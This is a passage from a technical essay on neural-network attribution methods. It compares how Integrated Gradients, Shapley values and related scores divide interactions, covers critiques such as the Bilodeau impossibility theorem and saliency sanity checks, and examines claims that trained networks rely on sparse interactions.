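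Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term among its variables in proportion to their exponents. At each point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, every variable has moved the same fraction α of the way. If a term's exponents add up to k and variable i has exponent κᵢ, that variable contributes κᵢα^(k−1) times the term's value at the input. The average of α^(k−1) along the line is 1/k, so variable i gets the share κᵢ/k. For 2ab + a²b, a gets 1 + 2/3 and b gets 1 + 1/3, while their Shapley values are both 3/2. By the same rule, "impress" scored 2 − 3(2/3) − 3(2/3) + 5(2/4) = 0.5 under Integrated Gradients when c² replaced c.

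Researchers disagree about whether exponents should affect how a product is divided among its variables. If x₁ has exponent 100 and x₂ has exponent 1, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. *Distributing Synergy Functions* describes the equal split as unsophisticated. Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may be better for images because Integrated Gradients tends to favour bright pixels. Integrated Gradients divides a single term in proportion to its exponents, regardless of pixel brightness, but it can favour brighter pixels when terms are added together. For a²b + ab² with a = 3 and b = 1, it gives 7 to a and 5 to b, while the Shapley value gives 6 to each.

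An exponent affects the output only when a variable is between its baseline and its full value. If the question is about whole words, which are either in the review or not, I see little reason for exponents to affect the answer.

### Three principles for fair sharing

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging these rules:

- **Low approximation error:** the scores should cover almost all the terms of the Taylor series.
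- **No unrelated allocation:** an effect should go only to the variables that produce it.
- **Complete allocation:** the shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

The table shows their verdicts. Some of the methods are variants of those described earlier. Prediction Difference is occlusion averaged over several baselines, and occlusion-patch masks a whole patch of pixels and assigns the total change in output to each pixel in the patch. DeepSHAP applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor and DeepLIFT RevealCancel treat the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately.

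| Methods | How they divide an interaction | Principle violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value, DeepSHAP | Equally among members | None |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | In proportion to exponents | None |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Half to positive and half to negative contributors if it involves both, then by exponent | None |
| Occlusion, Prediction Difference | All of it to every member | Complete allocation |
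| Occlusion-patch | All of it to every pixel in each patch it touches | Unrelated allocation, complete allocation |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Partly to variables outside the group | Unrelated allocation |
| Gradient × input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | They use one first-order term per variable | Low approximation error |

Deep Taylor can attribute an effect to an unrelated variable. It passes relevance only to inputs that raise a unit's activation, so if two inputs that lower it also interact, it assigns the effect of their interaction to the other inputs.

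The principles rule out some methods but still allow many others. For example, unmasking the words only in the order "never", "fails", "impress" gave them scores of −1, 2 and 1. This rule satisfies all three principles because it assigns each interaction entirely to whichever of its words is unmasked last. Yet it gives "never" and "fails" different scores, even though they are interchangeable in f. Deng and colleagues say that meeting the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal.

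For methods that work backwards through a network, such as DeepLIFT, the proofs cover one layer at a time, and good behaviour at every layer doesn't guarantee good behaviour overall. DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function. A rule that divided up the effects of the whole function would produce the same scores for both.

The experiments offer modest support. Deng and colleagues compared the derived formulas with the actual scores of seven methods on small models of handwritten digits, and the errors were at most 2.69% on a network with smooth units. However, they computed only first- and second-order Taylor terms and made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. If the noise was small, two orders would approximate almost any smooth function well, so the result may not carry over to a fully masked baseline.

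Deng and colleagues also checked the principles against other measures. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity on small networks. On larger image classifiers, these methods' highest-scoring pixels fell inside the labelled object slightly more often on average. The researchers add that people's idea of where the object is need not match what the network uses.

### Does gradient × input ignore interactions?

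Gradient × input gives "never" a score of 4 in the phrase, although the word's independent effect is −1. The score is the sum −1 + 3 − 3 + 5, and the last three terms are interactions. This conflicts with Deng and colleagues' treatment of the score as an independent effect, one that doesn't depend on other variables.

The discrepancy comes from the point where the series starts. The main text starts at the baseline, where the slope for "never" is −1. The proof for gradient × input, in an appendix, starts at the full input, where the slope is 4. Going from the full phrase to the masked one, the series is

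0 = 2 − (4 + 4 + 1) + (8 + 2 + 2) − 5.

Now 4 is a first-order term. But it measures the effect of removing "never" while the other two words stay, and that effect depends heavily on what those words are, so calling it independent is misleading.

The baseline series gives a clearer account. When the baseline is zero, multiplying a variable by the slope of a term gives κᵢ times that term. Gradient × input therefore counts each term k times in total, where k is again the sum of its exponents, and Integrated Gradients corrects this by dividing by k. For the phrase, gradient × input counts the single-word effects once (0 in total), the pair effects twice (−6) and the three-word effect three times (15), for a total of 9. It therefore violates complete allocation relative to the baseline series, as occlusion does. LRP-ε does too on ReLU networks, where Deng and colleagues prove that its scores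 equal those of gradient × input.

Deng and colleagues' experiment couldn't have exposed the problem. Gradient × input had an error of exactly 0 even on the smooth network, where the other six methods were off by 0.8% to 2.7%. We would expect this if both sides of the comparison used the slope at the input, because the two formulas would then be identical. They mention that a preliminary version of their work started every series at the input, so the proof may be left over from that version.

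### Two networks with the same scores

Even a rule that divides everything fairly loses information, because it reports only the totals. Let g be the purely additive network that has the same Shapley values as f:

g = (2/3)(a + b + c).

Both networks output 2 for the full phrase, but removing "never" changes the output to 4/3 in g and −2 in f. An editor who relied on the word's score when cutting it would expect a slightly less positive review but could get a clearly negative one.

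We can list exactly what the scores miss. Take the expression ab − (a + b)/2. It equals −1/2 when exactly one of "never" and "fails" is present, and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values are all 0, because each word's half of the pair effect cancels its individual effect of −1/2. So anyone could add this expression to a network a thousand times over without changing a single Shapley value. There is one such expression for each pair and another, abc − (a + b + c)/3, for the triple. The two networks differ by a combination of these four:

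f = g + 3[ab − (a + b)/2] − 3[ac − (a + c)/2] − 3[bc − (b + c)/2] + 5[abc − (a + b + c)/3].

The Shapley value reduces 2ⁿ − 1 dividends to n scores. For three words, seven dividends become three scores, so four dimensions are lost. For ten words, 1,013 of the 1,023 dimensions are lost.

For three words, comparing the results of several attribution methods can recover the missing information. The Shapley value gives "never" a score of 2/3, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/4. The difference, 5/12, is 1/12 of the three-word effect, so that effect must be 5. Combining these methods' scores with the occlusion scores then determines all the other dividends.

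With four words it no longer works. Consider

h = (a − d)(b − c).

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, occlusion, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give every word in h a score of 0. Swapping b and c turns h into −h, which reverses the sign of a's score. But the swap doesn't involve a, so a's score must also stay the same, which means it is 0. The same argument works for the other three words, and for any linear method that treats all variables alike. Yet h is 1 when only a and b are present and −1 when only b and d are. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore not evidence that a network lacks interactions.

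*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes a direct measure of the loss, the Shapley residual, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to quantify how far a model departs from the additive behaviour that Shapley values assume. Calculating it exactly requires too much computation for a language model, whose output has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The paper instead computes a Shapley-Taylor score for a pair of inputs at each entry of the output and combines these scores into a single magnitude, which shows how strongly the two inputs interact but not in which direction.

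### The score of a group depends on who counts as a member

Attribution scores also depend on how finely the input is divided, which is why "never fails" had a Shapley value of 0.5 as one variable, but Shapley values totaling 4/3 when split into two. Zheng and colleagues call this discrepancy a conflict of attributions. They call a group of variables treated as a unit a coalition.

The difference comes from how the three-word dividend of 5 is split. Merging the two words adds up the dividends inside the coalition, −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, and the dividends it shares with "impress", −3 − 3 + 5 = −1. The merged variable gets all of the 1 and half of the −1, for a total of 0.5. The separate words together also get all of the 1 and half of each −3. But they get two thirds of the 5, because they are two of its three members, while the merged variable is one of two and gets half. The gap is 5 × (2/3 − 1/2)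 = 5/6.

For an interaction among t variables, m of them in the coalition, the members' combined share is

- m/t if they are separate
- 1/(t − m + 1) if they are merged.

Treating a coalition as one unit changes its share of an interaction's credit only when the interaction includes at least two members of the coalition and at least one outsider. Zheng and colleagues use the phrase "raining cats and dogs", which a language model might split into five tokens, with "rain" and "-ing" separate. If the model responds only to the complete idiom, those two tokens together get 2/5 of the credit. If the person explaining the output uses words instead of tokens, "raining" gets 1/4, even though the model is the same.

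Zheng and colleagues regard such conflicts as unavoidable and propose a new score for a coalition S:

φ(S) = Σ (|S|/|T|) × [I_AND(T) + I_OR(T)], summed over every T ⊇ S.

The coalition's attribution, φ(S), counts only interactions that contain every member of the coalition S, and gives S a share of each in proportion to the coalition's size. Interactions that contain only some of the members go into a separate conflict term. φ(S) and the conflict term add up to the sum of the members' Shapley values. If the network never uses the members separately, the conflict term is zero and φ(S) equals that sum.

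This explains the new score but not the original conflict. The gap between 0.5 and 4/3 came from the three-word effect, which contains all of "never fails" and so isn't part of the conflict term. For the five-token idiom, φ is 2/5 for "raining", with no conflict, although merging the word's tokens lowers its Shapley value to 1/4.

The new score also depends on how one divides the outputs between AND and OR effects. The two mixtures shown earlier both reproduced the outputs for the phrase exactly, with the same minimal total size, but they give "never fails" different scores. The last column shows Q, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a measure of how far a network treats the coalition as a unit. Q is the total strength of the interactions that contain the whole coalition, divided by the total strength of all interactions that involve any of its members. Each interaction is weighted by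 the share of its inputs that belong to the coalition.

| Effects used for the phrase | φ for "never fails" | Conflict term | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividends only | 6.33 | −5 | 0.56 |
| Five-term mixture | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Six-term mixture | 2.33 | −1 | 0.89 |

The score and the conflict term add up to 4/3 in every row. The outputs provide no reason to prefer either of the two mixtures, so φ has no single value here even when the outputs are known exactly.

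Q did well when Zheng and colleagues tested it on small networks trained on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. It averaged 0.95 for groups that only ever acted together, 0.59 for groups that sometimes acted together, and 0.01 for groups that never did.

The contrast was weaker on film reviews. "Mesmerizing performances" had a Q of about 0.74 on BERT-large and almost the same on LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had 0.43 on BERT-large. The coherent phrase scored higher, as it should, but 0.43 is still far above the 0.01 of a false group in the artificial functions. Q varied so much for "never fails" that I would want to see whether other equally short lists of effects preserve this order.

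Zheng and colleagues also applied φ to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than people do. Professional players chose ten stones on a board as the input variables, and the researchers held the rest of the board fixed. The method scored groups of stones by how much they helped White. Some of the groups were classical shapes the players had marked, and others came from the network's strongest interactions. The researchers suggest that players could learn new patterns from them.

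A simpler response is to choose the units before computing scores and keep them fixed when comparing explanations. Anyone who has the dividends can still merge units later by adding dividends together, but the word scores alone are not enough to do this. In both f and g, "never" and "fails" score 2/3 each, but "never fails" as a single variable scores 0.5 in f and 4/3 in g.

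## Can attribution scores predict how a network will behave?

People often use attribution scores to predict how a network will behave. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, which is a question of algorithmic recourse. A hospital may want to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark, a spurious feature that the network should ignore. Both questions concern inputs slightly different from the real one. But Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide up the difference between the output and a baseline output, and it isn't obvious that they give any information about the effects of small changes to the input.

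Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that made this unsupported inference when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

### Guessing from the scores

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the prediction as a hypothesis test. The user picks an input x, a variable j and a distance δ, and asks how the output changes as xⱼ moves within δ of its current value while the other variables stay fixed. If xⱼ is income, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with xⱼ, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores, and a rule converts them into a probability of rejecting the null.

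Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- **Specificity:** the lowest probability of keeping the null, among all networks for which the null is true.
- **Sensitivity:** the lowest probability of rejecting the null, among all networks for which the alternative is true.

A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem says that no rule based on the scores can do better:

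specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores sum to the network's output minus its baseline output, which is averaged if the baseline is a distribution. Linearity here concerns only networks without interactions, whose output is a sum of one-variable functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and requires that xⱼ get the score it would get from fⱼ alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. In a network without interactions, the two properties determine the score of xⱼ, which is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

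The theorem also requires two assumptions. The first is that xⱼ can take values more than δ from its current value, and that its baseline value is sometimes that far away. A black pixel compared with a black baseline fails this condition, but its SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are then 0 for any network.

The second assumption is that the possible networks include functions that match either candidate answer near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the candidate answers are themselves piecewise linear. Linear models can't, and anyone who knows the baseline can work out a linear model's slope from its scores.

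### Equal scores, opposite slopes

The proof constructs two networks that the scores can't tell apart. Suppose the applicant's income is 1 on some scale, the baseline is 0, and we want to know what happens between 0.5 and 1.5. Consider

- f₁(x) = 3x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)
- f₂(x) = 5x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Between 0.5 and 1.5, f₁ has a slope of 1 and f₂ has a slope of −1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the applicant's income, so income scores 2 in both. If no other variable has an effect, all the other scores are 0.

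Any rule receives the same scores from both networks, so it must reject the null with the same probability p for each. The null is true for f₁, so specificity is at most 1 − p. The alternative is true for f₂, so sensitivity is at most p, and the sum of specificity and sensitivity is at most 1.

If the baseline is a distribution, the same construction works by tilting the line outside the neighbourhood until the average baseline output has the right value, which is why the baseline needs some probability there. Tilting the line can also produce any score. For example, a network could match f₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and still give income a score of −100 if its output at the baseline were 102.

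The three-word phrase has the same problem. If we add 2c(1 − c) to f, where c is the presence of "impress", all eight outputs stay the same, and so do the Shapley values and the interactions. That was also true when c² replaced c, but this time the Integrated Gradients scores don't change either. Yet reducing c from 1 to 0.9 lowers the original output from 2 to 1.9 and raises the new one from 2 to 2.08.

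The theorem as stated doesn't cover variables with only two values, such as words, which are normally either present or absent. In a network without interactions, the sign of such a variable's score correctly shows whether removing it raises or lowers the output. With interactions, it may not. For example, when both words in ab − (a + b)/2 are present, their Shapley values are 0, but removing either word lowers the output by 1/2. The inference about cancer trials is therefore unsafe, even though the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no eligibility criteria.

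### The gradient, and an average case

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, which correctly answers the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for detecting whether a variable has an appreciable effect nearby. If the change in output is either below δε/2 or above δε, for some chosen ε, we can use the gradient to distinguish the two cases when δ is small enough.

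Their printed statement is slightly too strong because it uses the same δ for every differentiable network. No such δ exists, since a function can be flat at x and bend sharply very close by. The proof works if δ can depend on the network. Even so, SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no comparable guarantee, because f₁ and f₂ have equal scores however small the neighbourhood is.

The guarantee includes no threshold for how small the change must be. In the modified phrase, the slope for "impress" is −1, which correctly predicts that fading the word a little raises the output. But the output peaks when c is 0.75, and removing the word completely lowers it to 1.

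A worst-case theorem could in principle depend on a few strange networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over a very simple family:

f(x) = axⁿ − x,

where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they state that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1.

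When n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 1/2. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws.

The proof requires a baseline with a mean of zero, a condition missing from the proposition. If the baseline is the single value 0.9, the printed condition still holds for n = 2, but the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because over a short distance the change in output is close to the slope times the distance. The scores are misleading here mainly when the baseline is far from the input.

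### Ten networks on each of eight datasets

Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so the scores of real networks might still be informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone), and three were standard sets of small images. For each network, they took 20 test examples. For each feature of an example, they made 20 copies of the example and shifted that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten.

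The researchers used the outputs on these copies to determine the correct answers. For recourse, the answer was "yes" if the average output was higher after increasing the feature than after decreasing it. For spurious features, it was "yes" if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. The researchers then predicted "yes" whenever the attribution score was above a threshold, using its absolute value for spurious features, and compared true and false positives at 40 thresholds.

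SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost every dataset and both tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The version of LIME tested fits a linear model to inputs with a little random noise rather than to masked inputs, so its scores resemble a smoothed gradient.

The recourse result is weaker evidence than it appears because it relies on a poor decision rule. Suppose a linear network's output equals income, and an applicant earns 0.5 less than average. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, so it gives income a score of −0.5. The rule then wrongly predicts that a raise would lower the output. It makes this mistake for everyone with a below-average income, even in a network this simple. Dividing the score by the signed difference between the applicant's income and the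 average would correct the prediction.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem when the baseline is the average. It generally did better in the experiments when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because no example is then below the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published applications, so people do read scores this way. The problem with signs can't explain the results for spurious features, because the rule used absolute values there.

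The image results are harder to interpret. A gradient should predict the effect of a change as small as 10% to one pixel, but it didn't predict it well. The researchers suggest that image networks are more complex than networks trained on tables. They also mention that much smaller changes sometimes left the output unchanged because of rounding, so some of the correct answers at 10% may have been mostly numerical noise.

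### Do the scores depend on the network at all?

An easier requirement is that the scores change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compares the two networks' heatmaps.

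The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

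Some later researchers used these tests to rank or discard attribution methods, and others objected. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond mostly to the digit too, so two similar heatmaps could both be correct. They designed tasks where trained and random networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The heatmaps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object, while those for an untrained network highlighted both objects. This was true of guided backpropagation as well as the plain gradient.

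Guided backpropagation therefore passes the revised test. But Yona and Greenfeld take this as a reason to doubt the tests, not to trust the method, since a test that both methods pass is no basis for preferring one over the other.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring regions of images and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the fall in output much better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did. This conflicts with the randomisation test, which ranks guided backpropagation below all three.

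They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure, SSIM. For two heatmaps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the similarity when C is small. The test counts low similarity as good, so a method that ignores the network and prints noise gets an excellent result. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them here for the wrong reason.

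The other part comes from randomising only the top of the network. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a correct heatmap must leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, and found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. If the outputs have changed little, the explanation should not change much either.

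Researchers still run randomisation tests, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. After full randomisation, the heatmaps built into its image model had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, while the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

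A method can pass such a test and still not predict how a network will behave. Integrated Gradients scores change when the weights do, at least if the scores keep their signs, but the method still gives f₁ and f₂ the same score.

### Equal predictions, different explanations

An organisation usually picks one model from several that would do the job about equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether that choice affects the explanation. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets with yes-or-no labels, then compared SHAP rankings on the examples where all five models predicted the same label.

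The rank correlation between two models' attribution scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, two models rated the same defendants high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other. On census data, sex was regularly among the top three factors for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model, so the result of a fairness audit could depend on which model was audited.

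A separate comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as much as a linear model did with a tree. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of training and calls it a limitation of the main claim that model class drives the disagreement.

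The scores can still be correct. A network that computes 2c ignores "never" and "fails", and gives the full phrase the same output of 2 as f does. Its Shapley values are 0, 0 and 2, against 2/3 each for f, and both sets are correct. The models in the study only had to agree on the label, so one could be barely above the threshold and the other nearly certain. They also differed in accuracy, with the logistic regression at 79.2% on average and the tree-based models between 81.8% and 82.7%.

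The evidence for the cause is also weaker than Thackshanaramana suggests. In an experiment meant to rule out training randomness, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. XGBoost may not use the seed with its default settings, so the experiment may have compared two identical models. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the tree-based models and logistic regression. With LIME instead of SHAP, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

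Thackshanaramana offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. The proof assumes that the models being compared make the same predictions. According to the proof, two tree-based models that agree on ever more data become the same function, so they must get the same scores. But the same reasoning applies to a tree-based model and a linear one, so the gap would disappear.

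The practical advice still holds despite these problems. Anyone with several candidate models can compute the scores for each and check whether they agree. When four models had an average correlation above 0.7 on an example, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data as the success rates, so they may work less well on other data.

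### What the worst case leaves open

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that have a small set of reasonable properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can have all of these properties at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. In the saturated network described earlier, Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1. This correctly measures the output's rise from the baseline, but it is wrong as a prediction of the effect of a small change, because the slope is 0.

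The theorem also assumes that the rule must work for every network in a rich class. Someone who knew that training favours smooth or nearly additive functions could rule out networks like f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory leaves this possibility open. Their experiments suggest that such knowledge doesn't help much in practice, but they used small networks and simple threshold rules.

Attribution has a better record at showing where in an image the network finds its evidence. Yona and Greenfeld's paired images are a controlled example, because the task determines which object matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven methods on eight image networks and found clear differences in how well they located objects, with SmoothGrad ahead of both plain gradients and gradient × input. It found no detectable difference between the methods on faithfulness correlation,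 which compares scores with the effects of masking (p = 0.57), but with only eight networks it could detect only large differences.

Running a network on a changed input shows directly how its output changes, without relying on attribution scores. A lender can enter an applicant's higher income and run the model again. If a raise would also change the applicant's savings, the lender can change both entries.

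Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a network responds to a variable anywhere in a given range. The calculation requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the variable does, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output within a range of 0.05. If the output has changed by 0.01 at some point, it must have changed at least slightly at every point less than 0.01 away, which covers at least a fifth of the range. A run at a random point therefore has at least a 20% chance of finding the effect, and 11 such runs find it more than 90% of the time. The method never reports an effect when the variable has none.

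The number of runs needed grows quickly when several variables may have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark, assuming that the point of greatest change isn't near the edge of the range. If that point is in a corner, where every pixel is at its limit, the detectable region is half as wide in each of the ten directions, and the same chance of success takes about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the runs avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, unless one knows more about the network than how steep it can be.

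## Do trained networks rely on only a few interactions?

Ten words have 1,023 possible interactions, but Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims that only a few dozen have sizeable effects in a well-trained network, and that these are enough to reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. The group calls them primitive inference patterns, the basic units that make up the network's output.

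A list of interactions can be short and accurate without describing how the network gets its answer. There is fairly good evidence that the lists are short, but much weaker evidence that they describe the network's inference.

### What would be true of any function

The dividends exactly reproduce the network's output on every masked input, which the group calls the universal matching property. Dividends computed from any table of numbers reproduce that table in the same way, so the property is not evidence about networks.

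In a table of random outputs for ten words, the dividends of large groups tend to be large, because each one adds and subtracts many unrelated outputs. Typically, well over half of the 1,023 dividends would be more than 5% of the size of the largest. By contrast, a network in which the ten words' effects just add up has at most ten nonzero dividends. Only experiments can show where trained networks fall between these extremes.

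### How many interactions are large?

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) reported that sparse interactions appear in many kinds of network after sufficient training. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) plotted the sizes of interactions for a wider range of networks, using data that included tic-tac-toe positions, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and three-dimensional shapes. In every case, a few interactions were large and most of the others were close to zero. The paper calls an interaction salient if its absolute effect is more than 5% of the largest absolute effect for the same input.

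They also tested three language models on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose ten words from each sentence as input variables, which gives 1,024 possible masks per sentence. The table separates sentences by whether the average output rose steadily as more words were left unmasked, a condition that matters for their theorem.

| Model | Sentences with a steady rise | Salient interactions in those | Salient interactions in the rest | Upper bound from the theorem |
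| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

These counts are far below what random outputs would produce, but they are averages, and the number varied a lot between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the average was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so some sentences must have had many more. A small fully connected network trained on tabular data about television news averaged 54 salient interactions, with the threshold raised to 10% of the largest interaction.

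The counts also cover only ten words per sentence, so they don't measure how many interactions a whole sentence has. Dividends depend on which words are treated as variables, so a different choice of ten could give a different list of interactions.

A low count of salient interactions doesn't guarantee that they predict the outputs well. If 970 interactions each had 1% of the largest effect, none would be salient, but together they could add up to almost ten times that effect. Ruling this out requires predicting the masked outputs from the salient interactions alone. Qin and colleagues' finding that a small share of the interactions nearly reproduces the outputs is therefore more useful evidence than a count.

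### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues also tried to prove that we should expect sparsity. Their proof follows ū(m), the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all the ways of keeping m of the n variables. It assumes three conditions:

- Very large groups don't interact, so I(S) = 0 for every group with more than M variables.
- The average output never falls as more variables stay, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
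- The average output doesn't collapse under masking, so ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) for some positive constant p.

These conditions are fairly intuitive. An interaction among a hundred variables would disappear if any one of them were missing, and Ren and colleagues regard such a fragile pattern as a sign of overfitting. A good classifier should become more confident as more of an object comes into view, and it shouldn't lose nearly all its confidence when something covers part of the object.

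To connect these conditions to interactions, take a group of k variables. If we keep m variables at random, the probability that the whole group stays is C(m, k)/C(n, k). Writing A(k) for the sum of all the dividends of order k, we get

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] A(k), summed from k = 1 to M.

Setting m′ = 1 in the stability condition gives ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1), and ū(m) can't be negative because it rises steadily from ū(0) = 0. The curve therefore stays between 0 and m^p ū(1). With p = 1.2, for example, the output for all ten words is at most about 16 times the average output for one word.

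The formula for ū(m) is a polynomial in m of degree at most M. If M is much smaller than n, a polynomial that stays within these limits can't have very large coefficients, so A(k) can't be very large either. Ren and colleagues show that A(k) grows roughly like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

The last step goes from the sum of the dividends to the number of large ones. Positive and negative dividends partly cancel in A(k), so let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of their absolute values. If τ is the threshold for a salient interaction, each one contributes at least τ to that sum. The number of salient interactions of order k, written R(k), therefore satisfies

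R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|).

When the threshold and the amount of cancellation are fixed, this bound grows like n^(p+δ), much more slowly than the number of possible groups. For 100 words and p + δ = 1.2, n^(p+δ) is about 250, while there are about 75 million possible groups of five words.

The proof doesn't refer to the network's architecture. Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task and appears when the task requires the network to respond smoothly to partly masked inputs.

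### How much does the theorem explain?

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on the same three language models. Interactions among many words were usually close to zero, and the average output rose steadily for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The average values of p were between 1.11 and 1.18. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the theorem explains the low interaction counts.

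The bound does not set a fixed limit on the number of interactions, because δ and η(k) both depend on those interactions. It also becomes weak when positive and negative effects cancel, since η(k) is then close to zero. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* that the interactions language models lose during fine-tuning mostly involve many words, and that their effects cancel almost completely.

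If we substitute the definition of η(k), the bound becomes

R(k) ≤ Σ |I(S)| / τ, summed over the groups of order k,

which is true of any list of numbers. If the upper bounds in the table come from the measured interactions, the fact that the counts fall below them doesn't test any of the three conditions.

The setting for M was also very permissive. In the comparison with the bound, Ren and colleagues used n = 10 and M = 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of nine particular words is present, and ignores the tenth. The average output is 0 with no words, 0.9 with one word and 1 with two or more, so it never falls as words are added, and it satisfies the stability condition with p = 1. The network satisfies the other conditions too, yet all 511 non-empty groups of the nine words have a dividend of +1 or −1, which makes about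 half of all possible interactions salient.

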